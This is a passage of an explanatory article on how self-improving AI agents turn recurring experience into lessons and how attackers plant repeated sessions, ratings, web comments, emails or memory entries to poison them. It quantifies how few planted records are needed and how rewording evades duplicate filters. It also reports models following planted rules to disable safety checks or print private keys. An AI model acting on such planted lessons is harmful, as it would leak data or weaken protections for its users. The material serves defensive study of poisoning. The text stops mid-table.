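# Telling genuine recurring lessons from planted repetition in self-improving systems

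## How systems turn repeated experience into lessons

A self-improving system is an AI system that uses its accumulated experience to change its later behaviour. It is usually built on an agent, a program in which a large language model works through a task by running commands, opening files and calling other software. An ordinary agent loses what it learned when the session ends. If it needed six attempts to discover that a company's message server listens on an unusual port, it will probably need six again in the next session. A self-improving system keeps the discovery by writing it down or training on it, and starts the next session with it.

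A lesson is anything the system keeps and applies to later tasks. The system draws lessons from its experience pool, which is its collection of records (session logs, traces of completed tasks, ratings, documents). Promotion is the step at which a pattern seen in the pool becomes a lasting lesson. Many of these systems rely on recurrence to decide what to promote, because a fix that appears in five sessions probably isn't the result of luck, as a single appearance might be. But an adversary can also create recurrence by repeatedly supplying the same false or harmful pattern. Such a planted pattern can look much like a real one in the pool.

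### From records to lessons

The machinery differs a lot between systems, but the order of work is roughly constant. The system collects records of what happened and filters out the broken or irrelevant ones. It then extracts candidate patterns, typically by having a language model read the records and propose what to learn. It promotes some of the candidates, and later sessions reuse them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, write one round of this, for systems whose lessons are written skills, as

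$$S_{t+1} = S_t \oplus E(F(T_t), S_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the pool of records at round $t$, $F$ is the filter, $S_t$ is the current set of lessons, and $E$ is the language model that reads the filtered records alongside the current lessons and produces an update, which $\oplus$ applies. Extraction and promotion both happen inside $E$, so the decision to keep a pattern as a lesson may rest solely on one model's reading of the evidence, with no separate check afterward. The process also feeds back on itself, because agents using the lessons $S_{t+1}$ produce the records for the next round.

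A lesson can take three forms. The first is stored memory, a collection of notes from which the agent retrieves whatever seems relevant to its task. The second is a written skill, a text file, often with scripts attached, that describes when and how to do a recurring job. The agent loads it when a task matches. The third is a change to the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, made by further training on past experience. People can open and edit memories and skills, but they can't read a trained tendency from the weights in the same way.

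The distinction between memory and skills is less clear than it sounds because both are text. Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, reports how the team at Warp, which makes a terminal and coding environment, distinguishes them: skills are procedures that somebody changes deliberately, whereas the agent writes and continually changes memory on its own as it works. By that standard, many "skills" in automatic systems are more like memory, because no person reviews the changes.

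### SkillClaw: one skill set from many users

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SkillClaw* that different users of personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which let users install skills from a central hub, keep running into the same wrong argument formats and mismatched tool calls. Each agent eventually works out a fix, but the fix is lost when the session ends. SkillClaw is meant to share those fixes among users.

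Each user's agent uploads its sessions to a central service. A session record holds the whole chain from the user's request through every action and error message to the final answer, because most skill failures are procedural and leave no mark on the answer itself. The service notes which skills each session referenced and groups the sessions accordingly:

$$\mathcal{G}(s) = \{\tau_i \mid s \in \mathcal{K}_i\}$$

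where $\tau_i$ is a session and $\mathcal{K}_i$ is the set of skills it used. Sessions that used no skill go into a group of their own. Ma and colleagues call the result a natural ablation (an ablation is an experiment that varies one component to see what it does). The skill stays fixed while users, tasks and environments vary, so a comparison within the group shows where the skill works and where it breaks.

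A second agent, the evolver, reads each group and chooses whether to refine the skill, create a new one or make no change. It reads successful and failed sessions together, using the successes to identify which parts of the skill to leave alone and the failures to identify what to correct. If the evidence is thin, it is supposed to make no change. At night the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day's sessions, and a model compares the outcomes for task success and stability. If the new version does better, every user has it the next morning.

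Ma and colleagues tried this with eight concurrent users over six days on WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 realistic agent tasks, with Qwen3-Max as the only model. Scores on search and retrieval tasks rose from 22.73% to 34.55%. Scores on social interaction tasks rose from 54.01% to 60.34% on the second day and then stayed flat, and only one skill update in that category entered the shared pool in six nights. The lessons were mundane; one of the first that passed for search tasks was to confirm that an input file exists before parsing it. Ma and colleagues describe the study as small in scale, and it is better evidence of what the system does than of how large the gains would be elsewhere.

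They also claim that the deployed skills cannot get worse, because only improvements pass the nightly comparison. I would say only that a new skill has to beat the old one on the tasks the validator runs, which come from the same day's interactions that suggested the change. A skill with a harmful side effect could still pass if none of those tasks tested for it. Chen and colleagues add that SkillClaw's quality checks depend on how the operator configures the system, and that the checks assess the quality of a session or skill but not whether its source is trustworthy.

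Ma and colleagues argue that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to distinguish a general improvement from a personal quirk. Pooling sessions from many users supplies that evidence, but it also lets strangers write to the pool from which everyone's lessons come.

### Trace2Skill: separate analysts, then a merge

The second system, *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gets its experience from a set of tasks with known answers rather than from many users. It runs an agent with fixed weights on these tasks and labels each run as a success or a failure. It then sends the successes and failures to different analysts, which are copies of the same language model in different roles.

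The success analyst reads a run once and writes down any behaviour that looks reusable. The error analyst can open the files the run produced, compare the output with the correct answer, and try out a fix before proposing it. If it cannot find a causal explanation for a failure, the system drops that failure from the evidence. Each analyst sees one run at a time and proposes one patch, a suggested edit to the skill.

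The patches then go through a hierarchical merge. Merging $|\mathcal{P}|$ patches in groups of up to $B$ takes $\lceil \log_B |\mathcal{P}| \rceil$ levels. If $B$ were ten, for instance, 323 patches would shrink to 33, then 4, then a single update. At each level the model removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and follows an instruction to prefer prevalent patterns and discard idiosyncratic ones. Ni and colleagues argue that because each patch comes from one run, edits that recur across independent patches are evidence of systematic properties of the task.

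In one spreadsheet experiment with 323 patches, four procedures dominated, each drawing on between 16% and 55% of the patches. They included recalculating formulas and reading them back after writing, checking the target cells before submitting, and deleting rows in an order that doesn't corrupt the file, all of which guard against real hazards. With the resulting skill, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models passed 69.83% of 200 held-out tasks, compared with 48.33% with Anthropic's human-written spreadsheet skill. It passed 56.00% with ReasoningBank, a memory system that retrieves the closest past lesson for each new task, built from the same runs. But one skill that the smaller model wrote from scratch lowered the larger model's score by 7.7 points on another scoring of spreadsheet tasks.

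Recurrence does find good lessons here, but the argument depends on the patches being independent. They are independent in the sense that each analyst worked alone on one run. The merge does not check whether the runs themselves had separate causes.

### Three occurrences, two tasks, thirty days

In both of those systems a language model judges informally whether a pattern recurs enough. An explicit rule is easier to examine. One comes from pskoett, in *self-improvement*, a skill that a developer of that name publishes for coding agents. With the skill installed, an agent logs errors, corrections from the user and better ways of doing things in a set of text files. Each recurring problem can carry a stable label, a count of occurrences, and the dates when the agent first and last saw it. When the same problem comes up again, the agent finds the entry by its label and raises the count. It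 should promote the pattern when all of these hold:

- the count has reached at least three;
- the pattern has appeared across at least two distinct tasks;
- the occurrences fall within a 30-day window.

Promotion here means writing a short preventive rule into the files that the agent reads as standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In one of the skill's examples, an agent tries to install a project's dependencies with npm, the more common package manager, and fails because the project uses pnpm. The log entry describes the incident at some length, and the promoted rule is one line naming the right tool.

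The thresholds are a design choice, and pskoett reports no experiment to support them. An automated variant of the same skill, Agent Skills' *Self-Improvement CI*, follows the same general idea. It has the agent favour recurring signals over conclusions from a single run, and send uncertain or high-impact recommendations to a person. pskoett also lets an agent promote a learning that doesn't meet the three-part rule if it seems broadly applicable, and advises the agent to promote "aggressively" and add the entry when in doubt.

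The author seems to have become more cautious about that advice. An earlier version of the edition for OpenClaw, pskoett's *self improving agent*, had the agent promote patterns that met the conditions. A later version, pskoett's revised *self improving agent*, only has it consider them, and describes the conditions as "candidate signals, not proof". Rereading an old entry also no longer counts as a new occurrence, so it can't inflate the count. The pnpm line now has the agent look up which package manager the project declares, so that a stale lesson does less damage. A security scan on the registry that distributes the skill, ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent*, identified a related risk that wrong entries could persist and steer later sessions. It recommended that the user approve each promotion into long-term instructions.

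### A loop in daily use

Warp runs a similar feedback loop on its own open-source repository, with hundreds of contributors and thousands of code reviews. Segner describes two skills linked by human feedback. The base skill holds the instructions for a job such as sorting incoming bug reports. A second agent, the improver, runs on a schedule, gathers people's comments on the first agent's work, and proposes a small edit to the base skill. In one case, the sorting agent left off a label that signals that contributors can start writing a specification. A maintainer commented on the issue to explain what he had expected and why, and the improver turned his comment into a proposed edit.

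Unlike the rule above, Warp's loop has a person review every edit before it takes effect and doesn't require repetition, since one detailed explanation from a senior engineer can outweigh many thumbs-up ratings. Warp advises assuming that some feedback will be wrong and filtering whose input counts. The account appears on the website for Claude, whose models Warp uses, and gives no before-and-after measurements, so it is evidence that such loops are in use but weak evidence about how well they work.

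### Why repetition is good evidence, and who can fake it

Without an adversary, requiring a lesson to recur is quite a good idea, because it can filter out nearly all accidental lessons while keeping nearly all real ones. Suppose a pool holds 30 records, and some accident has a 1% chance of showing up in any one of them. For example, a network error might clear just after the agent renames a file, so that renaming the file looks like the cure. The chance of seeing this at least once is about 26%, so a system that learned from single records would pick up a lot of false lessons. The chance of seeing it three times or more is only about 0.3%, whereas a real regularity that shows up in 30% of records will reach three occurrences about 99.8% of the time.

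If a thousand different accidents were possible, about three would still get through, which is one reason to ask for a second task as well. The calculation also treats the records as independent draws, and one outage that hits everybody on the same afternoon breaks that assumption even though nobody planted anything.

An adversary breaks it on purpose by poisoning, which means corrupting a system through the data it learns from. The relevant adversary here is fairly weak. Chen and colleagues describe a legitimate but untrusted contributor who can add a limited number of records to the pool but cannot edit the system, other people's records or the lessons themselves. This contributor can read the published skills but not the private pool or the extracting model's instructions. In a system like SkillClaw, any user fits this description, as does one party running several accounts that look separate,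 known as Sybil identities. Trace2Skill has no such users, but Chen and colleagues point out that records can also come from people who supply tasks, from compromised monitoring data, or from outside services whose output ends up in a trace.

In a better-known attack, someone plants a malicious document where an agent will retrieve it, and the document goes straight into the context for one answer. Here, a contributor's records take effect only if the extracting model selects something from them to keep. The system then writes the harmful lesson itself and applies it to later tasks, possibly for every user. Promotion is therefore a trust boundary, a point where material from untrusted people turns into instructions that the agent follows.

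Whether a model extracts a lesson from a pattern depends mostly on support, the number of records in the pool that show the pattern. The model can dismiss a single odd record as an accident, a user's quirk or an irrelevant detour. Several consistent records resemble the experience the system is meant to learn from, and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues a handful was often enough to produce a lesson. The rule that filters out accidents therefore also rewards deliberate repetition.

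In a project where several people's reports feed the log, one contributor can meet all three of pskoett's conditions by describing the same invented problem in three sessions, on two different tasks. The 30-day window sets no minimum gap, so all three sessions can happen in one afternoon. The log template has a field for the kind of source (conversation, error or user feedback) but none for the person behind it, so this contributor's reports would leave the same count as reports from three people who ran into the same broken build.

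## Working out who can plant a pattern and how few repetitions it takes

Outsiders can plant a pattern in two ways. Some write to the experience pool directly, by contributing sessions or rating answers. Others write web pages, packages or emails that the agent reads while it works, and the content enters the pool through the agent's own records. Whoever decides what a system may learn needs a list of both kinds of outsider, with an estimate of how many times each would have to repeat a pattern before the system adopted it. Published estimates range from a single click to thousands of documents.

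### Planted sessions

The most direct measurement concerns uploaded sessions. Chen and colleagues call their attack PoisonedEvolution and break its success into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Inclusion:** the planted records get through the filter and reach the model that writes the skills.
- **Attribution:** that model treats the repeated behaviour as a practice worth keeping, and not as noise, a one-off event or bad advice.
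- **Realisation:** the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the text of the new skill.

The attacker alters records of tasks it has really completed so that a harmful step seems to explain each success, and the step's absence seems to explain each failure. The tasks and wording vary between records, but the harmful step stays the same. Chen and colleagues tried four harms: leaking confidential data, deleting source files, redirecting software installation to a registry the attacker controls, and switching off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins for all four, and no agent carried out any of the harms.

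The main experiment used 300 logs of a model doing spreadsheet tasks, converted into sessions that SkillClaw can read. Each trial mixed three altered sessions with 27 clean ones and ran one round of skill updating with SkillClaw's own prompts. A trial counted as a success if the text added to the skill matched a rule written in advance for the planted behaviour. This happened in 546 of 600 trials (91%), with 25 trials for each combination of six models and four harms. In a separate run, four models had to create the skill from nothing instead of refining an existing one, and 490 of 600 trials succeeded.

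GPT-5.4 adopted the planted behaviour in 70 of 100 trials and MiniMax-M2.5 in 87. The other four models ranged from 94 to 100, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger Qwen3.5 model adopting it every time. GPT-5.4 wrote the package registry into the skill in only 7 of 25 trials, which accounts for 18 of its 30 rejections, but it wrote in the switched-off safety checks in 24 of 25. An operator could therefore lower the risk by choosing a different model, but none of the six would have eliminated it.

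A smaller experiment varied the number of planted sessions and the size of the pool:

| Planted sessions | Pool size | Share planted | Trials in which the skill adopted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The largest increase comes between one session and two. The drop from 25 to 22 successes in the larger pool is small enough to be due to chance, and the five trials in the last row are too few to show much.

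An attacker needs few records but has to put some thought into each, because repetition alone wasn't enough. When Chen and colleagues inserted the behaviour at one point in otherwise clean evidence, without tying it to the outcome, it reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials. When they scattered it in fragments across records, it reached the skill in 11. When they made it look like the cause of success, it reached the skill in all 25. Phrasing mattered too. A version of the data leak adapted to spreadsheet work succeeded in all 25 trials, a generic version in 18, and one that used a side channel in none, although these versions differed in more than one respect.

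Trace2Skill was harder to poison. The planted records were three failed runs among 27 ordinary failures, and the behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Disabling safety checks was the behaviour SkillClaw adopted most often (146 of 150 trials) and Trace2Skill least often (28 of 150). Trace2Skill adopted file deletion in 124 trials and the registry change in 116. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Trace2Skill's error analyst, which looks for a missing capability that would have repaired the failure. A different registry can look like such a repair, but a relaxed check usually doesn't. An operator who tests a pipeline with one kind of harm may therefore learn little about how it handles another.

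All of these figures describe the written skill, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether agents would later load it and act on it. They also stopped after one round of updating. They turned off SkillClaw's optional quality checks on sessions and new skills, so the 91% applies to a deployment without them. A planted session that also records competent work might well pass those checks, but these experiments don't show how often. The planted records went in by the normal route and the filtering wasn't varied, so the experiment largely assumed that they would be included.

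Chen and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned skill was still useful. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, an agent using it fully solved 20% of the tasks and passed 36.5% of the individual test cases, compared with 18% and 34.9% for an agent with no skill. An operator who watches only for a collapse in performance would see nothing wrong. The test is weaker evidence that poisoning does not reduce performance, because they compared the poisoned skill with no skill rather than with a clean one, and used the same tasks that had produced the logs.

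### Ratings from ordinary users

Some providers train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so any user can add to the experience pool. A single rating seems to give a user little influence, because the user can't write the answer that the model trains on and the rating is one among thousands.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested that reassurance on two models with about seven billion parameters each. Their attacker writes prompts that make the model give a false answer about half the time, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. The models gave the false answer to 47% and 68% of such prompts, so one determined person could collect a hundred upvoted falsehoods with about 150 to 215 prompts.

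The attack planted 10% of the 2,000 rated answers in a training set to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 5% of the time before training and 65% of the time after the stronger version of the attack. For false financial news, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate to 73%, from 34% with no planted ratings. General ability, measured on a short standard test, barely changed.

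The results were much less alarming when Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead of offering two statements to choose from. The invented animal and the false news mostly did not appear, even with 2,000 planted examples in a set of 5,000. With 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, the model gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the model switched off a security check on web connections, as the planted examples did, in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 planted examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to change what it treats as true. If so, ratings pose a more serious risk of planting bad habits than of planting false facts.

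They also repeated the fictional-animal experiment with a second training method and report comparable effects, but the numbers were far lower, at about 11% in the forced choice and 5% in open answers. The number of ratings an attacker needs probably depends heavily on how the provider trains the model.

### Documents and comments on the open web

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, uses text from across the web, where almost anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The number of documents stayed roughly the same as models and datasets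 grew, so an attacker would not need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be out of reach for nearly everyone.

But the documents have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of that for comments posted on other people's web pages. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. They then put planted comments into stored copies of such pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through the tools that developers use to prepare training text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

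$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try $250 / 0.0013$ pages, or roughly 190,000. Only about 6,000 of those would have a comment section, and a program could post comments on them automatically. Graf and colleagues warn that the estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't show. The estimate is also based only on the filtering pipeline of the open Dolma 3 dataset.

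The 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but shifting a model's general preferences may take more. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that included praise for one brand over a rival. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, one planted token (a word or piece of a word) in every 100,000 raised this from 52.5% to 63.7%, and that was the lowest rate they tried. Such a model trains on about 52 billion tokens, so at around 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would need about 10,000 planted comments. To get that many through the filters, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages.

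Most of the effect disappeared after Graf and colleagues gave the models a round of instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, with no planted text in it. The shift in the largest model fell from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3, while smaller models kept more of theirs. A huge number of people can add text to pretraining data, but this looks like an inefficient and unreliable way to plant this sort of pattern.

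### Memory that needs only one write

Planting a pattern in an assistant's personal memory can be much easier, because many assistants will store something after seeing it once. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting recommendation. The prompt typically sat behind a button offering to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to keep treating the company as a trusted source.

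The companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and they could install ready-made tools to do this. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier. The report is therefore good evidence that companies have a motive to plant memories and can try it easily, but it provides little evidence of how many assistants now hold such memories. The request also arrives in the user's own input box, so a log that records only who spoke would attribute it to the user.

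Outside content can also reach memory without a click. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe four ways an agent writes to its long-term memory in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session when its working space fills up and keep the summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill. They tested attacks through these channels on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model. On average, the attacks got planted content into memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes, which saves material more freely.

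One of Dash and colleagues' attacks repeats a claim, sometimes reworded, across several of the inputs an agent reads in a single session, so that the claim looks important when the agent summarises. The claim entered memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. When they asked a related question in a new session, the stored claim affected the answer in 11% of those cases on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes. Overall, the attack worked about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 60% on Hermes. They don't report results for the same claim without repetition, so we can't tell how much the repetition added. But the results do show that an agent can treat several copies of a claim as emphasis before any rule about separate sessions applies.

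*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is difficult to use outside content to make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files, such as CLAUDE.md. If this holds generally, the most valuable target in a private workspace is fairly well protected from a hostile web page. But the evidence is thin. Gadgil and colleagues tried this during an initial exploration and say in a footnote that the attempts "do not trivially succeed". Their measured experiments start with the harmful content already in the file, so they don't test how it could get there.

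The results for personal agents are more worrying. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested content that arrives through a user's mailbox and found that it entered memory at "non-trivial rates" with every model and agent framework in the study. The two findings are compatible because rewriting a trusted instruction file stands out during a coding task, while saving a note about an email is ordinary work for a personal assistant.

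Once a harmful rule is in the file, whether it works depends on the rule and the model. Gadgil and colleagues planted three kinds of rule and ran ten trials with each of four models. A rule to install an outdated package with known security holes worked in 80% to 100% of trials on three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to print the user's private key, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 80% of trials. GPT-5.5 followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card in every trial, while Opus never did.

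The same study shows how a single planted rule can lead to repeated examples of a behaviour. In a two-session version of the private-key test, Haiku wrote the key-reading code into a new file in 60% of first sessions and all second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the first file, which already contained the code and made it look like normal practice in the project. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because each condition had ten trials, but a system that learned from those sessions would find two examples of the behaviour from one planted rule.

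A poisoned file doesn't always change what an agent produces. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave Claude Code and another coding agent files that urged them to leave out defensive checks. Across 36 programming tasks, the rate of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Gadgil and colleagues' rules named one specific action, which may be easier for an agent to follow than general advice to write worse code.

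How much the memory-file finding should reassure an operator depends on how the system promotes lessons. PoisonedEvolution works without telling an agent to overwrite anything, because the promotion step writes the lessons. An agent that ignores every instruction on a web page can still log the errors it met there, and that log feeds the promotion step.

### When the count matters and when the share does

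Much of the evidence above suggests that a large pool doesn't protect against a few bad records, though operators sometimes assume that thousands of good ones will dilute them. In Chen and colleagues' trials, planting one session in 30 succeeded 5 times in 25, while planting three in 100 succeeded 22 times, even though the planted share was almost the same.

The training results of Graf and colleagues allow a similar comparison. A model with 709 million parameters trained on about 11 times as much text as one with 65 million, so a tenfold smaller share of planted text came to roughly the same amount. At around 270,000 planted tokens, the preference of the smaller model shifted by 9.5 points and that of the larger by 11.1. At around 2.7 million, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6. Model size changed along with the data, so this isn't a clean test, but the amount of planted text predicts the effect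 much better than the share does. (This is before instruction tuning, which shrank the effect more in the larger model.)

Dilution fails because most clean records have nothing to say about the planted claim. Ninety-seven ordinary spreadsheet sessions don't contradict a lesson about where to install packages from; they just don't mention it. Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation for ratings: the planted examples all push the model in one direction, and the ordinary ones push in unrelated directions, so they don't cancel it. Suppose a pool holds $k$ planted records and $m$ honest records that bear on the same question. The share that matters is then

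$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

and the size of the rest of the pool drops out. If nobody else has touched the subject, $m$ is zero and the attacker holds 100% of the relevant evidence, whether the pool contains 30 records or 30,000. An attacker will therefore do best with a rare tool or an unusual error. In SkillClaw's groups, the relevant pool for a seldom-used skill is small to begin with.

Share does matter sometimes. If 20 honest sessions installed a project's packages in the normal way and three others claim that the normal way fails, the honest sessions can outweigh the claim, but only if the system compares the two sides. A system that just counts to three doesn't make that comparison. Share also matters when patterns compete for limited room. For example, Trace2Skill's merge favors prevalent patterns, so a planted one may lose to others that appear more often.

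The share of sessions that are planted also matters when the system reads only a sample. If a service holds 10,000 sessions and its model reads 100 chosen at random, there is only about a 3% chance that it reads any of three planted sessions. The attacker would have to plant 300 to expect three in the sample. Comments on the open web work similarly, because filters discard nearly all of them and the attacker has to post many more to make up for the losses. The attacker is still aiming for a certain number of surviving records. Chen and colleagues didn't test pools larger than 100, so we can only guess how three sessions would fare if the model read thousands.

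### Who could satisfy the three-occurrence rule

The table shows who could satisfy pskoett's rule of three occurrences in two tasks within 30 days, first in a private workspace with one user and one agent, then in a pool of many users' logs.

| Contributor | Private workspace | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can submit sessions | Only the user can | Three sessions on two tasks, perhaps an afternoon's work |
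| Someone with several accounts | No access | The same three sessions; extra accounts help only if the rule counts people |
| Author of a package, tool or web page that the agent uses | One change, then a wait until three tasks run into it | One change, and tasks by any user add to the count |
| Sender of emails or documents that the agent reads | A few messages, if the agent logs what they claim | A few messages to any of the users |
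| Supplier of a ready-made instruction file | No occurrences; the user copies the file once | No occurrences; whoever maintains the shared file accepts it once |

People who can submit sessions can plant a pattern in the shared pool but not in the private workspace. A rule that also counted separate users, as a pilot check by Chen and colleagues does, would require them to use several accounts instead of one. The supplier of an instruction file bypasses the rule in both settings. Gadgil and colleagues note that developers commonly copy such files from public repositories, and anyone who does so adopts every instruction inside.

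The author of a package or web page needs no access to either log. A single misleading error message can produce a new occurrence each time the agent encounters it, even when the tasks differ. A study of agents that answer questions by searching the web suggests how often this might happen. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to several such agents and found that they repeatedly retrieved the same few public pages. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

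Zhang and colleagues then simulated adding a short text to a single page of this kind, without altering the live web. Agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs on its topic. When they did, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned whatever the text promoted. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that roughly a fifth to two fifths of all reports on the topic would carry the planted claim. An agent that logged its findings would reach three occurrences after about eight to fourteen questions, all from one edit. Zhang and colleagues measured only reports, so it is an inference that the claim would become a lasting lesson, but a rule that only counts occurrences would not prevent it.

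Pooling logs across users makes this kind of attack easier, even when every user is honest and every report describes a message that an agent really saw. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a week, or about 43 in the 30-day window, and logs the problem whenever it meets the misleading message. If the message appears in one task in five, the count in a private workspace will easily pass three. If it appears in only one task in a hundred, the chance of three occurrences in the window is under 1%. Pooling the logs of ten such users covers 430 tasks and raises that chance to about 80%.

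## What the repeated items themselves can and cannot show

Suppose a shared pool contains three reports that the normal way of installing a package fails. The easiest response is to examine only the reports themselves. An operator can check whether they are copies of one another, whether any looks malicious, and whether they agree with what is already in the system's memory. These checks are an attractive first defence because they don't require user accounts, signatures or a history of where each report came from. But any check of this kind is limited in what it can establish.

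### Copies and independent reports can look identical

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a single-author preprint, starts with a lending case. Three analysts predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts write different, detailed arguments for the same prediction, all drawn from one credit-rating report. Each group produces three reports, but the first group has three original sources (the observations from which reports ultimately derive) and the second has only one.

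The proof uses a smaller version of this. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the start, and a report that is right with probability $p$. A second report arrives, and both say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the answer is yes stays at $p$. If the two reporters looked independently, they are both right with probability $p^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, so once they agree, the probability of yes is

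$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.7$, copies warrant 0.70 and independent reports warrant $0.49/0.58$, or about 0.845. A rule that sees only the reports gets the same input either way, so it has to give the same answer $q$ either way. The two correct answers are about 0.145 apart, and $q$ can't be within half that distance of both. It therefore errs by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. For any $p$ above one half, the unavoidable error is

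$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[p^2+(1-p)^2]}$$

Choosing $q$ at random doesn't help, because the same bound then applies to the expected error. The rule in the proof also uses the exact value of $p$, which a real system would have to estimate.

The gap between the confidence justified by independent reports and by copies widens as the number of reports grows. If each report has accuracy 0.7, three independent reports justify a confidence of about 0.927, while three copies of one report still justify only 0.70, so the unavoidable error grows to about 0.11. A rule that promotes a pattern after three occurrences implicitly relies on the higher figure.

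The result rules out a guarantee, but Bara says explicitly that similar wording can still be informative about a common origin. If two reports share the same odd misspelling, somebody probably copied something. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of agreeing pairs have a common origin, and that near-identical wording appears in 90% of those pairs but only 2% of independent ones. Near-identical wording then raises the probability of a common origin from 10% to about 83%.

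Those numbers hold only if nobody is trying to manipulate them. An adversary who knows about the check will reword the copies. In the same example, different wording lowers the estimated probability of a common origin from 10% to about 1%, so the reworded copies look more independent than reports the system knows nothing about. Each kind of content check should therefore be judged by how much work an attacker must do to get past it and how many honest reports it discards.

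### Removing near-duplicates

The obvious way to handle copies is to count similar reports as one. Bara tested this by varying the reports' wording and sources separately. For each of 200 invented companies, a small language model read short memos about quarterly revenue and estimated the total. Each condition used four reports, based on either one memo or four memos with independent errors. A program then replaced the written reasoning in each report with stock text, in either similar or varied wording, and left the estimates unchanged.

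The duplicate remover turned each piece of that text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and grouped pieces whose embeddings were close enough. Varying only the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, though a perfect method would have found no more groups. Drawing the reports from four memos instead of one raised the average by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a perfect method would have found three more.

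At the similarity threshold Bara had fixed beforehand, the remover wrongly merged 62% of pairs that had separate sources but similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that had one source but varied wording. No threshold brought the worse of these two error rates below 85%. When reports from a single memo had varied wording, the remover treated them as several sources, so its estimates were overconfident and its 95% ranges contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often.

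However, the 0.040 is less surprising given that the program that wrote the stock text never used the memo or the model's reasoning, so the text could not reflect its source. Ordinary reports would probably reveal more about their source, but this experiment can't measure how much. It covers the case where someone, such as an attacker, chooses the wording independently of the evidence. Bara describes it as a deliberately artificial stress test on one kind of task with one small model.

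A duplicate filter's errors on honest reports matter as much as its errors on planted ones. If three users run into the same broken build, their agents will log the same error message, perhaps using the same template. The filter would count these reports as one, leaving a true lesson short of the three occurrences it needs. But it would count an attacker's three sessions separately, because the tasks and wording varied between planted sessions in the attack that Chen and colleagues tested. The filter could then favour the planted lesson over the real one.

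*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measures how much rewording helps an attacker when the text has real content. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using passages found by a search. For each question, Lee and Kim had a language model write six passages supporting the same false answer in different words. They compared these with six nearly identical copies of one passage by running both sets through filters on 500 questions.

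One filter measured word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words across the two. The other compared the passages' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The last column gives the share of honest passage pairs on the same topic that the filter wrongly flagged.

| Filter | Threshold | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
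|---|---|---|---|---|
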